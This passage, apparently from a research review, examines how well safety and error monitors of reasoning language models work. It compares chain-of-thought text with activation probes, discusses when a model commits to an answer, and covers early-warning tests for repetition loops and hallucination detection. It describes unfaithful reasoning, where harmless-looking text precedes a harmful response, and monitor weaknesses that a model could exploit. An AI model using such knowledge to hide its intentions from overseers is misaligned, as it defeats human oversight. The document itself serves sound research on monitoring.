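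The researchers took requests from three safety benchmarks, including 313 from StrongReject, and let the models reason for a set number of tokens. They then cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model respond from that point. Each benchmark's automatic grader labelled the responses safe or unsafe. With up to 500 tokens of reasoning from s1.1-7B, the main 7-billion-parameter model, StrongReject alone yielded 10,263 labelled examples.

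The text-based monitors included GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, and ModernBERT, a text classifier that Chan and colleagues trained for the task. The researchers also applied the benchmarks' graders to the reasoning and predicted an unsafe response if the reasoning itself looked harmful. For comparison, they trained an activation probe on the model's internal state at the end of each sentence. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for s1.1-7B.

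| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at the base rate | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| ModernBERT | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| Benchmark's grader | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Activation probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

These scores measure how well a monitor picked out the safe responses, which were rarer than the harmful ones, so a score of 69.1 doesn't mean the probe caught 69% of harmful responses.

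People found the task hard too. Seven computer science graduate students judged 60 examples. Those who had first seen 100 labelled examples averaged an F1 of 52, and the others averaged 57, a difference well within the spread between individuals. The probe, trained on the same 100 examples, beat both groups and GPT-4.1. Several students said that the model could comply with a request that its reasoning had flagged as harmful.

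Chan and colleagues conclude that the text is often unfaithful and that the activations are more reliable. Their claim about the text is less certain than their claim about the activations. The researchers cut the reasoning short, so some of it probably stopped before the model had written down a decision, which would make it incomplete but not misleading. The probe also did not lead on every measure. For a Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters, it had the best F1, but the best text classifier had a PR-AUC of 61.1, compared with 54.2 for the probe.

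In a test with up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning, the probe could also use the first 20 sentences to predict the safety of a response that the model generated up to 50 sentences later. When predicting 50 sentences ahead, its F1 was about 50 to 60 with 30 to 40 sentences of reasoning, compared with 35 to 40 with five or fewer. The reasoning in this test averaged about 239 sentences, so a point 50 sentences ahead was usually still far from the end.

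When the target was the response after all the reasoning, the probe's F1 rose steadily from about 50 with none of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it. Chan and colleagues judge that a reliable prediction needs about half of the reasoning. The score of about 50 measures how well the probe predicts from the request alone, as the prompt-only classifiers in the previous section do.

It's unclear how far these results apply to current models. Within the s1.1 family, the probe's lead over the best text monitor on StrongReject didn't grow with model size: it was 17 points at 7 billion parameters, 8 at 14 billion and 8.5 at 32 billion. But all of these models are small by today's standards, and none had further safety training after learning to reason, as commercial models usually do. A model trained to work through a safety policy in writing might reveal its decision more clearly.

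The task matters as much as the models' size. A model can comply with a harmful request without any written reasoning, so its decision need not appear in the text. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about plans that need long reasoning. It may provide more about the growing range of tasks that a model like Astra can do without writing its reasoning down. The safest conclusion is that harmless-looking reasoning can come before a harmful response. Researchers would need to measure the gap between text and activations again on each new model.

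### Finding the first faulty step

A monitor can also check the reasoning for mistakes rather than bad intentions. In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a general language model check each new step of another model's reasoning, using the question and all the earlier steps as context. The monitor's prompt describes six faults: misreading the question, invalid logic, calculation errors, loops, drifting off the subject, and jumping to a conclusion. The monitor must not flag tentative remarks such as "Maybe X is true". If it finds a fault, the software stops the model.

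The researchers tested it on 600 pieces of faulty reasoning in which people had marked the first faulty step. They compared it with Qwen2.5-PRM, a process reward model for mathematics, and with SelfCheck (a different method from SelfCheckGPT), which regenerates each step and compares the two versions. They measured false alarms separately, on correct reasoning from two other sets.

| Method | First faulty step located | False alarms, ProcessBench | False alarms, BIG-Bench Mistake |
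|---|---|---|---|
| New monitor | 92.0% | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-PRM | 74.3% | 3.6% | 41.1% |
| SelfCheck | 33.1% | 59.1% | 53.5% |

SelfCheck often failed because the regenerated step contained the same error as the original. Self-consistent errors cause the same problem for checks on whole answers, and it seems to be just as serious for single steps.

The 92% may overstate how well the monitor would work in ordinary use. Two thirds of the test cases came from deliberate attacks on the reasoning, which tend to leave distinctive faults. Invalid logic, one of the most common faults in ordinary errors, was the hardest to find, at 77%. The result also depended on the list of faults, which the researchers had checked for completeness against the same collection that supplied the test cases. Without the list, the same monitor located only 59.3% of the first faulty steps.

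The monitor added little time. On school arithmetic problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash finished slightly sooner with it, probably because the monitor stopped some faulty reasoning early. With the monitor, the model's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 78.0% on those problems but fell from 85.0% to 82.3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The method needs the original reasoning as the model writes it, so customers who receive only a summary can't use it.

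The monitor can detect a reasoning error only after the model has written it, but it can still give early warning of a wrong answer. In the mathematics traces that Zhu and colleagues examined, the first error usually came early, so a prompt alarm would come before most of the reasoning was written. Locating the faulty step also shows where to cut the text before the model tries again. Wang and colleagues tested stopping the model but not restarting it, so it is still unknown how many answers a restart would correct.

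## When a model commits to an answer

A monitor that catches a faulty reasoning step can raise an alarm before the model answers, but the model may already have committed to an answer by then, meaning that the answer would rarely change. The text may not show when the model commits, so researchers measure this indirectly, and their measurements often disagree.

### Four measurements

| Measurement | Procedure | Sign of commitment |
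|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | Train a probe to predict the final answer from the model's activations partway through | The probe predicts the final answer |
| Forced answer | Cut off the reasoning and make the model answer at once | The forced answer matches the final one |
| Resampling | Let the model continue many times from the same point | Nearly all continuations end with the same answer |
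| Token uncertainty | Predict failure from the token probabilities in longer and longer openings of many responses | Longer openings stop improving the prediction |

Only the activation probe requires access to the model's internal state. Forced answering and resampling use only the model's output, but the caller has to give the model part of its reasoning to continue from, so customers who receive only a summary of that reasoning can't use either method.

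Suppose the model in the loan example chooses simple interest at token 50 of its reasoning. At token 300 it checks the result against a repayment table, which reveals the mistake in half of runs. If forced to answer at token 100, the model would say €13,000, and a probe might find the same figure. Both results would suggest that the model committed around token 50. But half of the continuations from token 100 would end with the right total, €11,600, so resampling would put the commitment at token 300. Token probabilities might be most informative at token 50, where the two formulas were almost equally likely.

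Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, deliberately produced this kind of disagreement. They took 90 points at which a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model had already reached the right answer to a mathematics problem, and at each one inserted a sentence that claimed there was an earlier error and gave a wrong answer. When the model had to answer immediately, it was right in 32.2% of cases and gave the inserted answer in 64.4%. When it could keep reasoning, it ended with the right answer in 93.6% of cases, compared with 94.4% without the false sentence. The forced answers alone would have suggested that the model had usually switched to the wrong answer, although it nearly always recovered.

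Some studies therefore also require the answer to be stable. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether a model can give the right answer at some point from whether its answer stays right at every later check. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) applied a similar rule to wrong multiple-choice answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes both images and text. In 33.8% of these errors, the wrong option had taken the lead by the midpoint of the reasoning and kept it at every later checkpoint. A monitor can apply this rule only after the reasoning is finished, because at the midpoint nobody can tell whether the lead will last.

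### Answers that settle before the text shows them

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) compared three ways to predict a model's final answer from part of its reasoning. It tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. The four-option questions came from MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA Diamond, whose science questions usually take several steps to answer.

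The activation probe combined information from all the tokens so far. On DeepSeek-R1's MMLU reasoning, it predicted the final answer with an average accuracy of 88.0% across all positions, compared with 31.9% for a simpler probe that used one token at a time. A probe trained on random labels reached 28.2%, close to chance, so the main probe was probably extracting the answer from the activations rather than solving the questions itself.

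For forced answering, the researchers cut off the model's reasoning, inserted the end-of-reasoning marker and the start of an answer, and recorded the probabilities of the letters A to D. Lanham and colleagues had used early answering in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) to test whether models rely on the reasoning they write.

The third predictor was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the partial reasoning. It named the option the text seemed to favour, or replied "N/A" if the text didn't yet favour one.

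On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, well before the reader was. On GPQA Diamond, all three started near chance and improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the gap between methods as the difference in how fast their accuracy rose along the reasoning. If the whole trace has length 1, a probe that stays at 90% while the reader climbs from 50% to 90% has a gap of 0.4.

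| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answers compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The gap differed greatly between easy and hard questions for DeepSeek-R1. It differed less for GPT-OSS 120B, where the gap on hard questions was more than half as large as on easy ones.

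A gap near zero doesn't mean the reader was as accurate as the probe. If the probe stayed 20 points ahead throughout, the two slopes would be equal and the gap would be zero. On GPQA Diamond, the probe and the forced answers were still somewhat more accurate than the reader.

The reader also had instructions not to solve the question and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. On an easy recall question, a reader allowed to solve it could often have predicted the model's answer immediately, because both models would probably be right. So the experiment shows that the reasoning had not yet revealed the answer, but a less restricted monitor might still have guessed it.

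Forced answering is especially relevant to output monitoring because, without using activations, it revealed much of what the probe did. An operator who can interrupt a copy of the reasoning and demand an answer doesn't have to wait for the model to write something revealing, as a monitor that only reads must. Each test needs only a few extra tokens. The method seems to work less well on small models. In the smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, forced answers fell behind the probe during the reasoning, possibly because the interruption was unlike anything in the models' training.

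Larger models also settled on an answer earlier on the same questions. Average probe accuracy on MMLU across all positions rose from 55.4% in a 1.5-billion-parameter version to 73.4% in a 32-billion-parameter version and 88.0% in the full model. The smaller versions apparently depended more on the written reasoning. This fits the evidence from GPT-6 Astra, which can do longer tasks without written reasoning than its predecessor.

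### Whether written doubts are real

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider". Boppana and colleagues tested whether these remarks came when the model had not yet settled on an answer. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in one answer was at least 90% throughout. These traces contained 0.020 changes of direction per reasoning step, compared with 0.045 in the rest.

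Written doubt is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty. But the claim in the paper's abstract that such moments occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in the probe's prediction is too strong, since they were only about twice as common in the less confident traces. The doubts also came sometimes before a shift and sometimes after it, depending on the model and the questions.

One of the paper's examples shows that the text can be misleading. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, even though the probe's confidence in one of them was over 90% from the beginning.

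Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found more of this late hesitation by forcing the model to answer after every sentence. They defined the commitment boundary as the sentence that produced the largest jump in the model's confidence. In gpt-oss-20b, a smaller version of GPT-OSS 120B, this jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest, so the model usually settled on its answer quite suddenly. It often kept hedging and rechecking afterwards, but this had little effect on the answer.

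The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens in a Gemma 4 model and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. Scalena and colleagues concluded that model family matters more than task difficulty, which seems to contradict *Reasoning Theater*. But they had removed every problem the model could already answer without reasoning. An answer would settle earliest on those problems, so removing them would hide much of the effect of difficulty.

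If a model settles on an answer early, an operator can save computation by stopping the reasoning there. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 when the probe's confidence passed a threshold. This kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and 50% on GPQA Diamond. (The abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond.) The saving on GPQA Diamond suggests that the model settled even some hard questions well before it finished reasoning.

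### Forking points

Resampling comes closest to the definition of commitment because it tests whether the final answer still changes. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, applied it to nearly every token. They took one GPT-3.5 response to each question. At each position they tried up to ten likely tokens, each with a probability of at least 5%, and generated 30 continuations from each. In simplified notation, the chance of ending with answer A from position t is:

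P(A at t) = Σ p(w) × P(A after w)

Here p(w) is the probability of token w at that position, and P(A after w) is the probability that a continuation after w ends with A. Suppose the next word in the loan example is "simple" with probability 0.6 and "monthly" with probability 0.4. If 5% of the continuations after "simple" reach the right total and 90% of those after "monthly" do, the chance of a right answer is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 39%. Once the software draws "simple", that chance drops to 5%. Bigelow and colleagues call such a position a forking token.

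In one example, GPT-3.5 had to identify an actress from her date of birth and a film. The right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia". From then on, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. The model's confidence in its answer went from about 40% at the first token to close to 100% by the last. A monitor that checked confidence only at the end would have missed the earlier uncertainty.

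A statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 63% of the responses to a letter puzzle, 43% on MMLU, 27% on school arithmetic and none on a simple coin-flip task. Most of the remaining responses kept the same likely answer from start to finish. Some changes came at words that mattered, such as a name or a number, but others came at an opening bracket before an unnecessary remark, which a reader would have no reason to suspect.

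Analysing a single response took about a million tokens and cost about $2, so the method is suited to research, not live monitoring. The study covered only 30 questions per task and one model that is now old.

*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski et al., 2026) applied resampling to behaviour, such as whether a model refuses a harmful request or sides with a user who is in the wrong. The researchers generated ten responses to each prompt from four open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the model and the behaviour, 23% to 88% of prompts led to more than one outcome. For the other prompts, the researchers treat the outcome as in effect settled before the model began reasoning, although ten samples can miss rarer outcomes.

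When outcomes varied, small differences in wording sometimes seemed to affect them. One model complied with a request in 7 of 10 continuations when its reasoning started with "Okay, so I need to", and in 4 of 10 when it started with "Alright, so I need to". With so few continuations, chance could explain the difference.

Kortukov and colleagues also trained probes to predict these outcomes, and the probes identified the more likely outcome in 64% to 91% of cases. Probes trained only on the final answers, which already contained the behaviour, were much worse at predicting it from the reasoning. The distinction De Negri and colleagues draw between detecting a failure and warning of one also applies here, inside the model.

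### Changing the course before and after

An answer that a probe can read early doesn't necessarily cause the final one. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes testing this by pushing the model's activations towards the opposite answer and comparing the effect with that of a push in a random direction.

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, applied a similar push, known as steering, at different points in a response. In their main example, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the model must find the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The right answer is a 3% profit. At token 114 the model wrote "loss", and its likely answer changed abruptly to a 3% loss. Steering towards the right answer worked fairly often before that token and almost never afterwards. Across positions, the success of steering correlated at 0.57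 with the probability that the model would have reached the right answer without steering.

This supports the idea that intervening gets harder after commitment, but the evidence comes from four examples and one 3-billion-parameter model. The researchers also tested only one kind of intervention, changing the activations while leaving the word "loss" in the text. Deleting the word might have worked better.

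Zur and colleagues then compared how well the eventual answer could be predicted from the text and from the activations. They trained one probe on the activations of Llama, which generated the text, and another on those of Gemma, a different model that only read it. On ten questions, the error in predicting the distribution of final answers was 0.11 with Llama's activations and 0.19 with Gemma's. Always predicting the most common answer gave an error of 0.85. The text therefore contained most of the useful information, at least for a probe trained to extract it, and Llama's activations added some more.

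Researchers can also edit the written reasoning itself, as Lanham and colleagues did in 2023. Scalena and colleagues changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition mathematics problems. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before the commitment boundary, and in 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers after it. The comparison is biased towards finding a difference, because when the researchers altered the earlier part, they also removed everything after the boundary, which left the model no later reasoning in which to correct the errors.

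Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how this influence changes from step to step. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and calculated the model's margin M, which is the score of the right answer minus that of its strongest rival, adjusted for differences between models. The effect of the corruption is:

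effect = 100 × (M(clean) − M(corrupted)) / |M(clean)|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the effect is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, the effect is −50, so the damaged reasoning made the model more confident in the right answer. Gemma-2-9B showed this second pattern. It got 99% of a set of logic problems right with an average effect of −52.5, so its answers evidently didn't depend on the reasoning in the normal way.

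Ye and colleagues report that the effect peaks at 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning and then declines. In their results, however, the peak came anywhere from step 5 of 8 to step 16 of 16, and it fell within the stated range for only three of the nine combinations of model and task. They acknowledge that a small effect late in the reasoning could mean either that the model ignored the late step or that the earlier steps were already enough to settle the answer. The three models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters.

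### Committed and persistent failures

These methods need activations, extra generations or altered text. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) looked for commitment using only the token probabilities of a single response. They calculated the average and maximum of five uncertainty signals, including entropy and margin, over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. They then used these figures in a simple classifier to predict whether the final answer was wrong.

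In a pattern called committed failure, the classifier predicts better from an early part of the response than from all of it. The proposed explanation is that the model commits to a wrong path, after which its token probabilities are mostly noise. The commitment point is the response length that gives the best prediction. With Gemma 4 31B on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, PR-AUC was 0.430 for the first 256 tokens and 0.374 for the full response. In persistent uncertainty, the full response gives the best prediction because the model remains unsure throughout. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, PR-AUC rose from about 0.76 with 128 tokens to 0.82 with the full response.

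The study covered 23 pairings of a model with a test and classified 14 as committed and 9 as persistently uncertain. A pairing counted as committed only if the early part did better, so the early part had to do better in all 14 committed pairings. This result therefore provides no independent evidence that committed failures exist, even though it would have a probability of only 0.5^14, or about 0.00006, if each pairing were a coin toss.

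Choosing the best of six lengths also favours the early part, because at least one length is likely to do well by luck. The early part beat the full response in at most 9 of the original 20 pairings at any single length. The number of pairings rose to 23 because the researchers split one of them, Gemma 4 31B on MATH-500, into four levels of difficulty. Three of those levels counted as committed, although no early part had beaten the full response in that pairing before the split. Models might commit at different points, and no single length would then suit them all, but an operator would have to find the right length for each model and each kind of question.

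Even in the committed pairings, the early part raised PR-AUC by only 0.013 on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.005 to 0.020. This average is probably too high, because it includes only pairings that the researchers selected for a positive difference. Of the 19 pairings they didn't split, only two had an early advantage clearly different from zero. Some of the advantage also has a simpler explanation, which is that averaging over a longer response dilutes an early burst of uncertainty, whether or not the model has committed to an answer.

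Thoria and colleagues also compared token uncertainty with agreement among 15 responses, for three models on GPQA Diamond. Agreement predicted failure much better, with a PR-AUC of about 0.78, against 0.42 for token uncertainty. Under their theory, agreement should mislead in committed failures, where the model would repeat the same wrong answer, but agreement also predicted failure far better for the one committed pairing. Self-consistent errors do occur, but this way of classifying failures doesn't seem to identify where they are common. Adding token uncertainty to agreement raised PR-AUC by 0.026 to 0.045, and none of the three gains was clearly different from zero.

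So the approach may help researchers describe how failures develop, but it doesn't yet give a monitor a dependable commitment point. The commitment point also describes a set of responses, and a single response may commit much earlier or later.

### When commitment comes first, and how it can change

A model is most likely to commit to an answer before its output shows any sign of it when it can do the task without writing out its reasoning. Recall questions are one example, and forecasting may be another. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that a model forced to answer immediately gave the answer it usually reached after reasoning on 67% of questions. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on questions similar to those in training. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), probes applied before the model had written any reasoning predicted with over 90%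 accuracy whether it would call an external tool.

In such cases, a monitor that reads the reasoning may be too late to detect a problem before the model commits to an answer. It could still examine the request, or force an answer at the start. When a task does need several written steps, the model can't settle on an answer until it has done enough of the work, so the text is more likely to show where the answer is heading. DeepSeek-R1's results on GPQA Diamond are the best example of this.

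A probe's high confidence in an answer doesn't prove that the model has committed to it. In another example from *Reasoning Theater*, DeepSeek-R1 was answering a question about Python 3, and the probe reached 90% confidence in an option that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote about the difference between the versions, and both its reasoning and the probe's prediction switched to the correct option.

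Zhou and colleagues measured how often a model loses a right answer it could already give. They took 379 points at which their 1.5-billion-parameter model could give the right answer, and generated four new continuations from each. All four kept the right answer at 348 of the points, and accuracy fell by only 3.6 percentage points overall. The losses were concentrated in a few problems, so a forced answer predicts the final answer much less reliably on some problems than on others. At the 12 points where the original response had ended with a wrong answer, only 47.9% of the new continuations kept the right one.

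Commitment also describes what a model will do if nobody interferes. The software can interfere by deleting the text that led to the answer, supplying a missing fact or inserting a doubt, as Theron did when he replaced confidence figures after a wrong step. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that the kind of intervention matters. Changing the model's internal confidence had a more reliable effect on whether it abandoned a proposed answer than rewording the proposal to sound more or less confident.

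An operator deciding whether to stop a response needs to compare the answer the model would give now with the one it would reach by continuing. Zhou and colleagues give the example of two responses that each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, so a forecast of the final result would be the same for both. If the current answer has a 75% chance of being right in the first response and a 25% chance in the second, stopping helps the first and hurts the second. In their experiments, even a rule that used the correct answers to stop each response at its best point would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 for a 7-billion-parameter one.

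None of these measurements shows by itself that a settled answer is wrong. A monitor still needs an independent check, such as a loan calculator that compares a forced answer of €13,000 at token 100 with the correct total. If the two differ, the monitor could raise an alarm 500 tokens before the response begins. But if the model would have corrected itself in half of those runs, half of the alarms would be false.

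## Measuring whether an alarm comes early enough

A monitor that flagged the first token of every response would warn of every failure, so a long lead time is informative only alongside the false-alarm rate. De Negri and colleagues cite one detector of repetitive text that raised alarms 1,306 to 1,872 tokens in advance, but with false-alarm rates of 24% to 34%. A fair test of timing requires responses labelled with the point where the failure begins, and a threshold chosen before the test to meet a stated error rate.

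PREWARN marks where the harm begins in a response and gives extra credit for an alarm before that point. Earlier evaluations usually lacked one of these. Some recorded how much of a response the monitor had read when it raised the alarm, but not whether the harm had already begun. Others, such as StreamGuard's test, marked where the harm began but gave no extra credit for an earlier alarm.

### A test on repetition loops

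PREWARN works for any failure that starts at an identifiable token. De Negri and colleagues applied it to repetition loops, in which a model repeats a phrase or pattern until it reaches its length limit. They generated ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts with Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and set the limit at 4,096 tokens. In the main test set, 3.2% to 8.6% of responses ended in a loop, depending on the model.

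Loops suit this kind of test because they occur without any attack on the model and have a fairly clear beginning. They are also easy to label, since a looping response always reaches the length limit and only responses that reach it need checking. Claude Sonnet 5 marked the loops and their onsets, and human reviewers checked its labels in the test sets. The reviewers confirmed 97% to 99% of the loops it had found and kept the onset it had marked in 74% to 92% of those.

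The onset is the first token of the first copy of the repeated text. If a solution ends with "Let me check this again" written 200 times, the onset is the "Let" of the first copy, before the model has repeated anything.

The researchers set each monitor's threshold on a separate validation set, allowing false alarms on 5% of sound responses. They then checked whether the first alarm in each looping test response came before the onset. The early-warning rate is the share of flagged loops in which it did.

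Some alarms will come before the onset by luck, especially if loops tend to start late. De Negri and colleagues therefore calculated the result for random alarms, which flag each token with the same small probability (about 1 in 10,000) and have the same 5% false-alarm rate. The table shows early-warning rates.

| Monitor | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only at the length limit | 0% | 0% | 0% |
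| Random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Low average entropy | 11% | 12% | 8% |
| High average token probability | 13% | 10% | 5% |
| Share of repeated word sequences | 30% | 36% | 20% |
| Activation probe | 66% | 59% | 26% |

The probe flagged at least 99% of the loops in every model. Its median first alarm came 172 tokens before the onset of the loop on Apertus and 137 tokens before it on Llama, which is about three seconds of warning at 50 tokens a second. On Mistral, the median first alarm came 108 tokens after the onset, so the probe usually gave no warning.

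The two confidence signals did worse than random alarms. They caught most loops, but only once the model was already repeating itself.

The text signal was somewhat more useful than the table suggests. The early-warning rate leaves out loops that never set off an alarm, which makes random alarms look better than they were, because they missed about two thirds of the loops. Of all loops, counting repeated word sequences gave early warning of 28% on Apertus, 35% on Llama and 20% on Mistral, compared with 8%, 10% and 6% for random alarms. The confidence signals stayed close to the random level. De Negri and colleagues explain that the repetition count flags responses that have been repetitive from the start, so it doesn't detect an approaching loop. It may still help an operator who can see only text, particularly on Mistral, where the probe gave early warning of only 26% of loops.

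A 5% false-alarm rate is also fairly generous. Only about 3% of Apertus's responses looped, so about 37% of the probe's alarms on that model would be correct. A stricter limit makes the probe's warnings much rarer:

| Allowed false-alarm rate | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43% | 18% | 8% |
| 5% | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| 10% | 75% | 72% | 38% |

Training small extra components in the layers below the probe more than doubled how many of the 256 tokens before the onset it flagged. This was largely because the probe started flagging looping responses much earlier, and the early-warning rate at the 5% limit rose only to 70%, 66% and 31%.

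### How monitors with the same AUROC can differ

The rule that raises an alarm only at the length limit had an AUROC of 0.999 on Apertus, almost the same as the probe's, and a higher AUROC than the probe on Llama and Mistral. But its alarm on Apertus came a median of 3,276 tokens after the loop began, when the loop had already filled the rest of the allowed length.

De Negri and colleagues altered the scores of three Apertus probes in ways that don't affect response-level AUROC, to show how much that metric leaves out. In one version they shuffled the scores within each response, which moved many high scores to the beginning. In another they kept only each response's highest score, which usually fell deep inside the loop. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the early-warning rate was 24% to 43% for the original scores, 95% to 96% for the shuffled scores, and 1% to 2% for the single scores.

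Shuffling isn't a usable method, because it needs scores from later in the response, but the same problem affects the choice between real probes. The researchers ranked 27 ways of training a probe by AUROC on the validation set, and also by how much of the 256 tokens before the onset each probe flagged in the test set. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.33, where 1 means the same order. When they used the timing measure on the validation set instead of AUROC, the correlation with the test ranking was 0.94. A developer who wants early warnings should therefore choose a probe by its timing.

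A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss most failures at the threshold in use. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. On Llama-3, a detector that reads the model's activations had an AUROC of 0.918 for one family of attacks but caught only 0.2% of them at a threshold that allowed a 5% false-alarm rate.

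If every attack scores higher than 94% of ordinary prompts but lower than the other 6%, the AUROC is 0.94, yet a threshold that flags only the top 5% of ordinary prompts misses every attack. Something close to this happened on Llama-2, where the detector caught 11% of the same family of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%.

### Why other failures may behave differently

The test's definition of onset makes it hard for text-based monitors to warn of loops. Repetition isn't visible until the second copy, and by then the onset has passed. If the onset were the start of the second copy, some alarms that now count as late would count as warnings.

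Response length can also help a monitor detect loops. On Apertus and Llama, a loop typically began after most sound responses would already have ended, so a monitor could do somewhat better just by reacting to how long the response had run. De Negri and colleagues say their probes may partly do this. Many other failures, such as a wrong date in a two-sentence answer, lack this clue.

Text could be more informative about other failures than it was about loops. The prompt alone often indicates that a harmful response is likely, and written reasoning can contain a plan or a mistake well before the answer does. The poor results of text signals on loops and the good results of probes are therefore weak evidence about those cases. Even for loops, the probes did worse on competitive programming and medical prompts, two sources that the researchers had kept out of training. The early-warning rate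 there was 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral. Nobody has yet applied PREWARN to false statements or harmful content.

### How quickly a detector can react

In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) studies the opposite question for false statements, which is how far a failure gets before the alarm. The paper treats this as a change-point problem, like those in factory quality control. A machine starts producing faulty parts at an unknown moment, and an inspector who measures each part wants to notice soon without stopping the machine too often when nothing is wrong.

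Itkin took 33 measurements at each token of a response, including text statistics, the model's log-probabilities and a score for whether a source text supports the statement. None requires access to the model's activations. The method assumes that these measurements follow one distribution, p0, while the text is sound and another, p1, once it turns false.

A standard way to detect such a change is the CUSUM rule, short for "cumulative sum". It keeps a running total of the evidence that the text has turned false:

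S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + log(p1(x(t)) / p0(x(t))))

Here x(t) stands for the measurements at token t. The logarithm is positive if they are more typical of false text and negative if they are more typical of sound text. The total can't fall below zero, so a long sound passage doesn't build up credit that would delay a later alarm. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. In this invented example, h is 3 and the false statement starts at token 4:

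| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Running total | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.4 |

The alarm comes at token 6, a delay of two tokens. A threshold of 1 would have removed the delay but caused more false alarms in text without problems.

There is a limit to how good this trade-off can be. If false alarms are, on average, at least γ tokens apart in sound text, then for large γ the average delay of any detector is at least about:

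ln(γ) / D

D is the average evidence each token provides after the change, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p1 and p0. Keeping false alarms that rare requires roughly ln(γ) of evidence in total, and each false token adds D on average. Itkin estimated D at 3.5 for these measurements. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the limit is ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

The value of D is uncertain. A different estimation method gave a value of 2.8 and a limit of 1.6 tokens. Both figures are probably too optimistic, because the calculation treats each token as independent evidence, although several of the measurements overlap from one token to the next.

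Real detectors were much slower. Itkin tested them on 2,700 responses from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people had marked unsupported passages, and 943 of the responses contained at least one such passage. The table shows the results at a rate of one false alarm per 100 tokens outside those passages.

| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
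| Boosted decision trees, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The two fastest detectors had an average delay of 11 to 13 tokens but caught under a third of the onsets. (According to the paper's abstract, every detector caught under a third, but the decision trees caught 40%.) Averaging over only the onsets that a detector caught can make it look fast because it missed the hard ones. Itkin therefore also counted each miss as a delay until the end of the response, which raised the average to between 56 and 66 tokens.

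Even 11 tokens is a long delay, because the average false passage was about that length. A typical alarm would come around the time the passage ended, when a reader of streamed text would already have seen the false claim.

One false alarm per 100 tokens is also a much higher rate than it may sound. The responses averaged roughly 120 tokens, so a sound response would set off 1.2 false alarms on average. Limiting false alarms to 5% of such responses would require an average of about 2,300 tokens between false alarms, if alarms were independent. The theoretical minimum delay would rise only to 2.2 tokens, because it depends on the logarithm of γ. But Itkin reports no results for real detectors at rates below one false alarm per 200 tokens.

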